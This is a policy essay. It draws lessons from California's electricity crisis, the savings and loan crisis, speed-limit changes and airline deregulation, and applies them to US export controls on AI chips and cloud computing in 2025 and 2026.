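For most of the twentieth century, the state set the prices California's large private utilities could charge, and the utilities generated much of their own power. A 1996 law changed this by letting power station owners sell electricity wholesale at market prices, up to a high cap, starting in 1998. The two largest utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sold most of their fuel-burning stations and began buying electricity in the new market.

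The state kept control of retail prices, freezing what households and businesses paid so that the utilities could use the gap between retail and wholesale prices to pay off old investments. This suited the utilities while wholesale power was cheap. The state also discouraged long contracts and steered the utilities into buying power a day at a time. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) reports that about 85% of sales went through a daily auction called the Power Exchange.

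In August 1999 the average price on the Exchange was $32 per megawatt-hour. A year later it was $166. If the frozen retail price had left a utility $60 to spend on each megawatt-hour, the utility would have lost $106 on each one it delivered at the August 2000 price, and it had to keep delivering. Its customers had no reason to use less, since their rates hadn't changed. One utility eventually declared bankruptcy and another threatened to. In January 2001 the Power Exchange stopped operating, and the state's Department of Water Resources took over most of the buying.

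Borenstein and his co-authors wanted to know how much of the rise came from market power, a seller's ability to push up the price by holding back supply. For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they estimated what the price would have been if every company had run each station whenever the price covered its running cost. They drew 100 random sets of breakdowns for each hour, because stations fail unpredictably, and averaged the results. The difference between the actual price and this competitive price was their measure of market power. They then split up what buyers spent between June and October:

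| Part of wholesale spending | Summer 1999 | Summer 2000 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating the power efficiently | $0.95 billion | $2.43 billion | 21% |
| Profits that sellers would have made under competition | $0.71 billion | $2.10 billion | 20% |
| Payments due to market power | $0.38 billion | $4.45 billion | 59% |
| Total | $2.04 billion | $8.98 billion | 100% |

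The middle row exists because every seller receives the price needed to cover the most expensive station's costs, so stations with lower costs profit even without manipulation.

The utilities' reliance on daily purchases probably made manipulation more profitable. Suppose a company can generate 1,000 megawatt-hours at $30 each and the daily price is $50. It makes a profit of $20,000 by selling everything. If holding back 100 megawatt-hours would raise the price to $70, it would make $36,000 on the remaining 900. But if it had already sold 900 at a fixed $50, holding back the other 100 would cut its profit from $20,000 to $18,000. Long contracts would therefore have removed much of the incentive to withhold power and protected the utilities from the daily price.

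The same faults had been present for two years without causing a crisis. Borenstein and colleagues found that sellers' mark-ups at any given level of demand for their stations were about the same in 1998, 1999 and 2000, but high demand for those stations became more frequent in 2000. In late summer that year, the state's total demand was 6% higher than a year earlier, but imports from neighbouring states had fallen by almost half, and the output required of California's own fuel-burning stations had risen by three quarters. A reviewer examining the market in the winter of 1998 to 1999 would have found an average mark-up of 1.9%, too small to distinguish from zero.

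Rising costs explain part of the crisis. Even in a perfectly competitive market, spending would have more than tripled between the summers of 1998 and 2000. The competitive price for August 2000 was $76, so the imaginary utility with $60 to spend would still have lost money. Market power made the losses much larger, but the retail freeze could have ruined a utility even without market power.

The 59% is also open to challenge. Brennan's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* (2003) argues that studies based on average running costs were bound to find market power whether or not it existed, because when every station is running at full capacity, the price has to rise above the running cost of the most expensive station to ration supply, even in a competitive market. Borenstein and his co-authors reply in effect that California had enough capacity in 2000, and that their method finds no mark-up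 in months when power was plentiful. They concede that their figure may include the effects of confusion and bad judgement by some power companies or the institutions that ran the market. Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn, using a different approach, also found evidence that large companies had withheld power. Market power was therefore probably substantial, though its exact share is uncertain. The final months are even harder to interpret, because federal regulators changed the market's rules in December 2000 and prices then rose further.

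San Diego's utility, smaller than the other two, finished paying off its old investments in 1999, so its retail freeze ended early and customers began to pay the market price. Their rates doubled in 2000. *Consumption Under Noisy Price Signals* (Bushnell and Mansur, 2005) found that consumption had fallen by 6% by the end of the summer. Customers seem to have reacted more to their recent bills than to current prices, so the response came late and continued for months after the old low rates returned.

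Lifting the freeze therefore protected the utility by moving the loss to its customers. It could do little about the wholesale price, because San Diego bought from the same market as everyone else. A 6% statewide cut in demand might have done more, since small changes in demand move the price sharply when nearly every power station is running. But nobody tried it, and a cut in September would have come too late to help in June. California's legislators could also have kept the freeze and let the utilities sign long contracts, which would have dealt with the danger at less cost to households.

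### Savings and loan associations

A savings and loan association took deposits from the public and lent the money to home buyers. In the 1970s, federal rules capped the interest it could pay depositors and largely confined it to mortgages. It also had to hold net worth (what it owned minus what it owed) equal to 5% of its insured deposits. A federal fund insured each account up to $40,000. Every association paid for this insurance at the same rate, however risky its loans.

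The trouble began before deregulation. Interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, while the associations were still collecting low fixed rates on mortgages they had granted years earlier. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 associations were insolvent, as the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* recounts. (The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, insured commercial banks, while savings and loans had a separate insurer with far less money.)

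Congress and the regulators responded by loosening the rules. A 1980 act began to phase out the caps on deposit interest. A 1982 act let associations invest in more kinds of assets and lend developers the full appraised value of a project. Regulators lowered the net worth requirement to 4% and then to 3%. They also dropped the rule that an association must have at least 400 shareholders, so one person could own it. Deposit insurance stayed, and the 1980 act raised its limit to $100,000.

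An example shows why this combination was dangerous. An association owes its depositors $100 million but has only $90 million. If it invests safely, its owner gets nothing and the insurer eventually loses $10 million. If it instead puts everything into a risky property scheme, it has a one-in-four chance of ending up with $120 million and a three-in-four chance of ending up with $60 million. The average outcome is $75 million, an expected loss of $15 million.

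| Investment | Owner's average gain | Insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | $10 million |
| Property scheme | $5 million | $30 million |

The owner prefers the scheme because the insurer pays if it fails. Depositors would normally object, but insured depositors get their money back either way. The old limits on investment had prevented such gambles, and the caps on deposit interest had made it hard to raise money for them quickly.

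The industry behaved much as in the example. From the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, its assets grew by 56%, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Brokers moved deposits in bulk to whichever association paid the most. Mortgages fell from 78% of assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986 as associations bought into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms. Loans to property developers probably caused most of the damage, however. Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

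The accounts hid much of this. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might owe $240,000 in interest and $40,000 in fees. The association would lend him $1.28 million and pay itself out of the loan, so it could report healthy income before he had built anything. Regulators could not act until an association was insolvent under these lenient accounting rules.

Examiners were also too few and too poorly paid to check the figures properly. In 1984 the average savings and loan examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC. In 1983 the office covering the south-western states moved from Arkansas to Dallas. Nobody had formally weakened supervision in the district, but the number of examinations fell by a third with the move, just as Texan associations were growing fastest.

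Rolnick and Boyd (1989), in *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance*, identify a less obvious loss from deregulation. The old rules protected banks from competition, and economists had criticised them for years for letting complacent bankers overcharge customers. But this protection also discouraged banks from taking large risks, because it made a bank's charter valuable and gave the owner good reason not to risk losing it. Once competition removed the easy profits, owners had less reason to be careful.

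Keeping the caps on deposit interest would have drained savings and loan associations of deposits. Savers were already leaving for money market funds, which had no caps and grew from $3.4 billion in 1976 to over $188 billion in 1981. According to the FDIC, experts had recommended since the early 1970s that the industry be deregulated, along with deposit insurance reform and stronger supervision. But Congress enacted only the deregulation.

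*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Curry and Shibut of the FDIC's staff, puts the final cost of savings and loan failures from 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry paid the rest. The total starts in 1986 because the industry's insurer became insolvent that year, and it omits about $3.5 billion that the insurer spent on failures from 1980 to 1982. Some published estimates reached $500 billion, partly because they added decades of interest on money the government had borrowed. Curry and Shibut leave out the interest because a loan's future payments, valued in today's money, equal the amount borrowed.

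Deregulation didn't cause all of the $153 billion cost. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent associations in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, most of it from losses that predated the new investment powers. The remaining $128 billion overstates what deregulation cost. At 9% interest, a $25 billion shortfall left open for seven years grows to about $46 billion without any new mistakes. The south-western economy also slumped in the mid-1980s, and in 1986 Congress withdrew tax breaks that had supported commercial property. Curry and Shibut list ten causes and don't try to divide the cost among them.

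Mutual savings banks help separate the causes. They had made the same kind of long-term loans and suffered the same losses when interest rates rose, and the government insured their deposits too. The FDIC supervised them more tightly and had the money to close the worst of them. Some failed later after bad investments, but at a far lower cost. This suggests that supervision and prompt closure mattered at least as much as the investment rules. However, the comparison comes from the FDIC, which is not a neutral judge of its own record against a rival agency's.

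### A higher speed limit

In 1974 the federal government required every state to lower its top speed limit to 55 miles per hour. States also had to keep the share of speeding drivers low or lose federal highway money. Highway patrols responded by concentrating on the interstates, where each hour of patrol deterred the most speeders. Access Magazine reports that the patrols took officers from other safety work, including drunk-driving checkpoints and truck inspections.

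In 1987 Congress let states raise the speed limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, and most did. Early studies looked only at deaths on the roads with the new limit. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, argued that deaths elsewhere might fall by more than interstate deaths rose, because patrols could move back to other work and drivers could leave winding country roads for faster interstates. They therefore compared statewide death rates in states that had raised the limit with those in states that hadn't. After allowing for long-term trends, the amount of driving, seat-belt laws and the economy, they found that the higher limit had reduced statewide death rates by 3.4% to 5.1%.

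Looking at the whole system was clearly right, but a death rate can be misleading. In the invented figures below, each unit of distance driven causes 3 deaths on ordinary roads. On interstates, it causes 1 death before the change and 1.2 after.

| Situation | Traffic on ordinary roads | Traffic on interstates | Deaths | Deaths per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 20 | 260 | 2.60 |
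| After, with the same traffic | 80 | 20 | 264 | 2.64 |
| After, and some drivers switch to interstates | 70 | 30 | 246 | 2.46 |
| After, and interstates attract extra trips | 80 | 30 | 276 | 2.51 |

In the last row, 16 more people die, but the death rate falls because the extra trips are on fairly safe roads. Lave and Elias adjusted for the total amount of driving, which should remove some of this effect.

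Few states kept the old limit, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The Los Angeles Times (1992) noted that death rates were already falling nationally and that the recession had steepened the decline. Cars were also becoming safer and drunk driving rarer, as the Transportation Research Board's *Managing Speed* describes. These changes would distort the comparison only if they affected the two groups of states differently, but an effect of 3% to 5% is small enough for modest differences to matter.

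Later evidence points the other way. Over the 25 years beginning in 1993, each increase of 5 miles per hour in a state's maximum speed limit was associated with death rates 8.5% higher on interstates and freeways and 2.8% higher on other roads. In total, the increases were associated with about 36,760 additional deaths, including 23,122 on the other roads, where deaths should have fallen according to Lave and Elias's argument.

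Both findings could still be right, because circumstances had changed. In 1987 the higher limit freed patrols from a federal demand that had distorted their work. After Congress abolished the national limit in 1995, increases had no such demand to remove, so drivers went faster without any improvement in policing to compensate. The later evidence covers far more increases and is the better guide to what raising a speed limit usually does, but it isn't a direct test of what happened in 1987.

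Even if Lave and Elias were right, raising the speed limit wasn't the only way to get the benefit. Most of the distortion came from the condition attached to highway money rather than from the limit itself, so Congress could have kept the limit at 55 and let each state decide where to send its patrols.

### Airlines, and the danger of studying only failures

Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and approved their fares. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out those powers. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety, and the government continued to run air traffic control. New airlines entered the market, inflation-adjusted fares fell, and many more people flew. The rate of fatal accidents continued to decline, although critics had feared that competition would lead airlines to neglect maintenance.

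Fares had already been falling for years as jets improved, so deregulation doesn't deserve all the credit for cheaper flights. Better aircraft, training and equipment also made flying safer, so the accident record shows only that freeing fares did no obvious harm to safety. Some passengers did worse after deregulation, especially on routes from airports where one airline came to dominate. Even so, few economists would bring back the Board.

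People tend to remember disasters, so airlines are a useful check on the other cases. Suppose governments partly deregulate 100 industries. In 60 of them, a leftover control conflicts with the new freedom, and 10 of those 60 end in disaster. None of the other 40 does. Someone who studies only the disasters finds a leftover control in every one and may conclude that such a control always leads to disaster, but only one in six of the industries with one ends that way. In this example, a leftover control is a reason to investigate a reform, but not enough to reject it.

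Four famous cases can't supply the real rate. They can show which conditions separate the disasters from a reform that went well:

| | California electricity | Savings and loans | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid when things went wrong | Utilities, then customers and taxpayers | The deposit insurer, then taxpayers | Mostly airlines' owners, lenders and staff |
| Could customers react? | Not while retail prices were frozen | Insured depositors had no reason to | Yes, since they saw the fares |
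| Supervision after the reform | Couldn't prevent high mark-ups | Weak, and weakest during the fastest growth | A separate safety agency kept its powers |
| Time before the harm was obvious | About two years | Several years | No comparable disaster |

### What carries over to AI controls

In both of the harmful cases, deregulation let people profit while somebody else carried the risk. Power companies gained from high prices that utilities had to absorb, and owners of savings and loans gambled with deposits that the government guaranteed. AI developers can also profit while others carry the risk, but for a different reason. The victims of a cyberattack that a model makes possible are mostly strangers to the developer and its customers, and no government insures them, so they carry the risk whether or not a leftover control shifts it to them. A closer parallel would be a law that protected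 developers from lawsuits once their models had passed an official test. Dropping the test's audits while keeping the legal protection would resemble deregulating the investments of savings and loans while keeping deposit insurance.

The remaining controls also gave people who might have limited the damage less reason to act. Frozen prices gave Californians no reason to save power, and insurance gave depositors no reason to ask what their savings and loan association was building. Some AI controls may have the same effect. If a bank buys an AI system because a regulator has approved it, the bank may do little checking itself and may not notice if the regulator stops examining applications properly. The effect is probably weaker for chip controls, since illegal buyers would not report their own purchases anyway.

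The harm took years to become obvious, and this delay is a greater problem for AI. California's electricity market looked healthy in mild weather, and rising property prices concealed bad loans. The worst AI harms may be rare, so years without a disaster are weak evidence that dropping a control was safe. Suppose a reviewer thinks the yearly chance of a disaster after a control is gone is equally likely to be 1%, as before, or 5%. After two years without a disaster, she should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 52%. She would need more than fifty years without a disaster to reach 90%.

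Economists could judge the California market because it produced a price every hour and regulators had detailed records of what each power station cost to run. No similar data exist on how much protection AI controls give. The savings and loan industry is the closer comparison because its regulators relied on figures that the firms prepared under lenient rules, much as regulators now rely on developers' own reports of training computation. The FDIC's account suggests that examiners should be in place before a government drops a control, because much of the loss has already happened by the time reported figures look bad.

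The people who exploited these reforms wanted money, and most of them acted legally, but they still found the gaps quickly. Between 1980 and 1986, regulators approved nearly 500 new savings and loans, and the new owners of associations included property developers, who could then lend for property development. A reviewer should expect the people who gain most from a missing AI control to seek out the gap too. Smugglers and foreign militaries may be harder to stop than property developers, because both will try to leave no accounts for an examiner to read, and a military buyer may keep going at a loss.

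Reform also gave people a reason to oppose correcting it. When the savings and loan regulators tried to tighten the rules in 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress opposed them, and the industry then fought attempts to refill the insurance fund. Correcting the rules also led to lawsuits. In the early 1980s, regulators had encouraged healthy associations to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count goodwill, an accounting item, towards their required net worth. Congress withdrew this concession in 1989, and 141 buyers sued the government. By July 2000 courts had awarded, or the government had agreed to pay, nearly $1.2 billion, though much of this was under appeal. Companies that build data centres around a relaxed chip rule would likewise lobby to keep it, and might sue over a change if officials had promised them the rule would last.

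The speed-limit case may also apply wherever a deadline or quota pulls staff away from more useful work. The 90-day deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences could have this effect at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau could check by comparing how many inspections and investigations it completed before and after the deadline. As with the 55 mph limit, relaxing the deadline might free staff for other work without weakening the licence requirement.

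Some mistakes with AI controls would be harder to reverse than any of these. A state can freeze electricity prices again within months, and an insurer can close a reckless lender before it makes more loans. If a government drops a chip control and restores it a year later, the chips exported in the meantime will keep working for years. Copies of a model's weights may never come back under anyone's control.

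## The chip and cloud rules after the AI Diffusion Rule was dropped

In May 2025 the United States dropped a set of chip controls, and over the next eighteen months it brought some of them back. During that time it also loosened a second control, on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Chip smuggling and renting had begun before May 2025 and continued throughout, so a reviewer has to separate the effects of smuggling, renting and H200 sales before judging how much protection the May 2025 decision removed.

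### What the 2025 rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost anywhere, with different terms for each of three tiers of countries. The top tier was 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Canada, whose companies could buy chips with little paperwork. The bottom tier was China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, for which the Bureau would refuse nearly every application. Most other countries, from India and Malaysia to Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier and faced caps.

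The caps used a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

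A typical middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders were exempt, and *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* puts the limit for these at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. Data centre companies could get permission for much larger quantities if they met the Bureau of Industry and Security's security conditions, which covered ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff.

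Capping chip exports to friendly countries makes some sense as a control on smuggling. If only 50,000 chips can enter a country, no more than 50,000 can be smuggled out, however poor its customs service is.

The objections were mostly about cost and diplomacy. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Chip makers stood to lose sales, and the rule put governments that considered themselves allies in the second tier. Some critics also expected capped countries to turn to Chinese suppliers, which would have reduced both protection and revenue.

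Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Bureau announced it would rescind the rule and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Bureau sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). No replacement appeared until November.

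### How an older duty came into doubt

The 2023 requirement to get a licence for sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad came into doubt because of where the AI Diffusion Rule had put it, even though it had nothing to do with the rule's tiers or caps.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the sequence in its guidance of 31 May 2026. The 2023 duty first had its own section in the export regulations and covered two classes of chip, the more powerful "a" and the less powerful "b". In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the duty for class "a" to another section and made it part of the new worldwide licence requirement. After the May 2025 announcement, the older duty for class "a" was therefore part of a requirement that the government had said it would not enforce.

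Perversely, the licence requirement remained clear for the weaker chips but became unclear for the strongest. The doubt applied only to sales to countries that had not required a licence before 2025. A sale to a Chinese company in Shanghai still clearly required one.

NTD's article, which matches the Reuters report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), says the Commerce Department itself created the opening. The chips included Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors and AMD's MI350x. The Bureau maintained that the duty had never lapsed, because it predated the rule that the Bureau had stopped enforcing. Both accounts may be correct, since the duty could have remained legally in force while some exporters believed it had gone. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered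 Entities* (2026) says the guidance responded to confusion in the industry.

The guidance restored certainty about future sales. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* warned exporters that the Bureau could now penalise a sale without proving that the seller meant to break the law. In June the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the duty covered servers and other equipment containing the chips.

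The guidance did much less about past sales. It directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests the Bureau considered some of those sales illegal. But until further notice, it let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that went to Chinese-owned firms outside China during that year. The lapse made counting harder because exporters who think they don't need a licence don't apply for one, and an application would have named the buyer and its parent company. Investigators could still try to match manufacturers' delivery records against company registers in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere.

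### Renting was already legal

A Chinese company that wanted computing power in Southeast Asia could rent it, so it didn't need the gap. The Bureau had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and the May 2025 decision didn't change that advice.

The best-documented cases, all of them legal, are in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for financial and scientific work. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips owned by a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

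The table shows how the law treated each route at four dates. It leaves out smuggling, which was illegal throughout.

| Route | January 2025 | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the strongest chips to a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia | Licence | Doubtful | Licence | Licence |
| Selling chips to a foreign data centre that rents heavily to Chinese firms | No licence in most countries | No licence in most countries | No licence in most countries | Licence |
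| Renting chips in the United States to a Chinese firm | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Selling H200s to a buyer in China | Licence, usually refused | Licence, usually refused | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case |

Only the control in the first row weakened because of the May 2025 announcement. The announcement did not change the second row, though the AI Diffusion Rule might have if the Bureau had enforced it.

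Tan notes that some analysts doubt how much renting matters, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is right for the largest models of 2026, but INF Tech's chips would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks, and Tencent's would reach it in nine days. These estimates assume that the chips are similar to the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and that they run at 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training.

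### Chips inside China

Smugglers have meanwhile been taking chips into China itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. At about one kilowatt for each H100 and its cooling, that would be 1.5 million H100s, or fewer of the newer models, which draw more power.

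Part of their evidence is public. By value, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Most of this gap isn't suspicious in itself, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

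The price is stronger evidence. Equipment arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia averages $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs and about what one full of AI chips would cost. The average jumped in 2026. Licensed sales can't explain much of this, since H200 exports had been minimal as of July.

Nanos and colleagues find about $11 billion of this trade in the 2026 statistics. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is roughly 220,000 chips, which would draw less than half a gigawatt. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must have arrived in earlier years or by other routes, and the estimate for that part depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The firm believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

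These figures can't supply the missing evidence about Chinese subsidiaries, because a chip that a Chinese-owned firm bought legally or semi-legally in Malaysia and kept there never passed through Chinese customs. Neither did any rented chip. A critic who cites the 1.5 gigawatts as a consequence of the May 2025 decision is counting different chips from the ones subsidiaries bought or rented abroad.

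Enforcement may also have weakened for reasons unrelated to the rules' wording. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the Bureau. The Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026.

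### The November 2026 rule

The replacement came into force on 19 November 2026. The Bureau issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, a very unusual arrangement. It does four main things:

- It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with Chinese or other embargoed parents.
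- It restores the licence requirements that applied before 2025 to countries already on American lists of security and weapons risks, and adds Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.
- It gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country is not an advanced AI chip.
- It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the tiers and the caps.

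The threshold is low by industry standards. The next table converts it and the other quantities in this section into H100 equivalents and the time needed for 10^25 operations, again assuming 16-bit numbers at 40% of top speed.

| Computing power | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the November 2026 rule | 12 million | 760 | 13 months |
| Small-order exemption in the 2025 rule, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 6 months |
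| INF Tech's chips in Indonesia | 83 million | 5,200 | 8 weeks |
| Tencent's chips in Japan | 540 million | 34,000 | 9 days |
| A middle-tier country's cap in the 2025 rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 6 days |

INF Tech's arrangement is about seven times the limit, and Tencent's is 45 times. A company renting just under the limit from one provider would need more than a year to train a model that the European Union presumes has systemic risk. By then, the model would be well behind the frontier.

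However, the company could rent from several providers. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, but seven unconnected data centres with different owners could perhaps each supply 11 million TPP to the same customer. Splitting the computing power this way would make it awkward to train one large model, but would not hinder running finished models or doing many small experiments.

The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or video viewer sees next. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But they run on the same chips, and a company like ByteDance both operates huge recommendation systems and trains language models. A data centre would have to know which of these its customer was doing, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers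 run.

The 90-day deadline for data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers falls on 17 February 2027. Those that neither get a licence nor stop serving those customers by then "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but weaker for one whose building is full, whose chips are paid for and whose Chinese tenant has signed, as many have, for five to seven years.

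The first reactions suggest that the threat is working anyway. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, by the firm's count, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. That figure measures disruption, and some of the lost business may have had nothing to do with China. Three weeks is also too short to see where the Chinese customers will go.

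Governments in the region have an interest in helping their data centres keep those customers. The Bureau has anticipated this and may impose penalties on countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### Data centres in the United States

The most obvious route still open to a Chinese company is to use chips inside the United States. It may rent them in an American data centre, and Nanos and colleagues point out that it may even build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Bureau can do little about this under present law, because it regulates exports, and a sale to a company operating in the United States isn't an export even if the company's parent is foreign.

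The Remote Access Security Act would change that by extending export-control law to remote use of a chip. Latham & Watkins report that the House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and this one was still not law in early December 2026. The Act would not close the route by itself, because it would only give the Bureau the power to write rules. Cloud providers would then have to check their customers or face civil and criminal penalties.

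Tan argues for closing both rental routes at once, because restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to move to American ones. As in the earlier two-route problem, closing one route achieves nothing if the other supplies just as much. If the harm is only that Chinese developers have more computing power, Tan's argument is hard to rebut.

But the routes differ in how much American officials can see and do. American law allows intelligence agencies to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and a court or regulator can make a domestic data centre cut off a customer within hours. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese firms have preferred to rent in other countries. In the displacement formula, each unit of computing power may therefore do less harm in Virginia than in Johor. If so, the November rule could improve protection even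 if many customers move to American providers. Many others may not move at all.

The order of closure matters for the same reason. The Bureau closed foreign data centres to Chinese customers first, which pushes them towards American ones, where Washington can watch them. The reverse order would have pushed them to places Washington could not watch. This is not a permanent solution, because a laboratory can hide behind an American front company and get the computing power without the scrutiny, and the intelligence is useful only if somebody acts on it.

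One argument for leaving rentals alone, which Tan reports, is that the government can use cloud controls only once, so it should save them for a more dangerous moment. Cloud controls may also provoke retaliation. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to the subsidiaries they own, and China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets. The two governments then suspended both measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the American suspension until 10 January 2027.

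That suspension leaves another gap, but a fairly small one for AI chips, because the 2023 duty still requires a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's subsidiaries, whether or not the parent is on a list. The gap matters more for a listed company that isn't Chinese, such as Megaspeed, which could own a firm under another name. The new country-wide licence requirement would catch most of those sales in Singapore, but not in a country outside the five.

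### Selling H200s to China

While one part of the government was preparing to close the rental route, another eased the rules on selling chips to China. Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell high-performance AI chips there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Bureau now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but the Blackwell generation does not.

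The conditions are strict on paper. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips. The seller must certify that the exports won't leave American customers without enough supply. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to stop unauthorised people using the chips remotely. Pillsbury adds that total shipments of a product to China can't exceed 50% of shipments to American customers.

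The cap is less restrictive than it sounds because it rises with the number of chips American customers take. If they have taken a million of a chip, half a million can go to China. By May 2026 the Bureau had approved at least 879,000 chips for China. If all of them were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, more than a thousand times the amount that a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. If 760 H100s in Malaysia are a threat to national security, several hundred thousand similar chips in China would seem to be one too.

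Hardly any of the chips have gone to China, and the Chinese government has shown little enthusiasm for buying them. It has pressed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips and has reportedly considered restricting imports. So the loosening has probably done little harm so far, but that depends on Chinese policy, which the American government doesn't control and which could change quickly.

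Beijing's position on the H200 could change partly because of the November rule. Tan suggests that easy access to better chips abroad was one reason Beijing felt able to do without the H200. A Chinese developer that could rent B200s in Japan had little use for an older chip at home. As that route closes, the H200 becomes more attractive, and the licences already approved become more dangerous than when the Bureau granted them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had already warned that the sales would give China high-end chips it couldn't otherwise get, and that the conditions would be hard to enforce. A government that is serious about the rental rule should review the H200 approvals before Chinese demand returns.

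### Whether the chip controls should go

Some people, most famously Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would go further and drop most of the chip controls. They argue that each restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware that the US government could one day withhold. Supporters of controls point out that China is short of computing power and that its companies have gone to great trouble to get American chips.

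The shortage is good evidence that China's own chips aren't yet an adequate substitute. Companies wouldn't sign five-year contracts in Indonesia or pay smugglers if they could buy equally good chips at home, and Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. The shortage is weaker evidence about the effect of the chip licences, because limits on chip-making machines also hold down China's production and Beijing has made the shortage worse by discouraging purchases of the H200. Nobody knows how much of the shortage would remain if Washington dropped the chip licences and kept the limits on machines.

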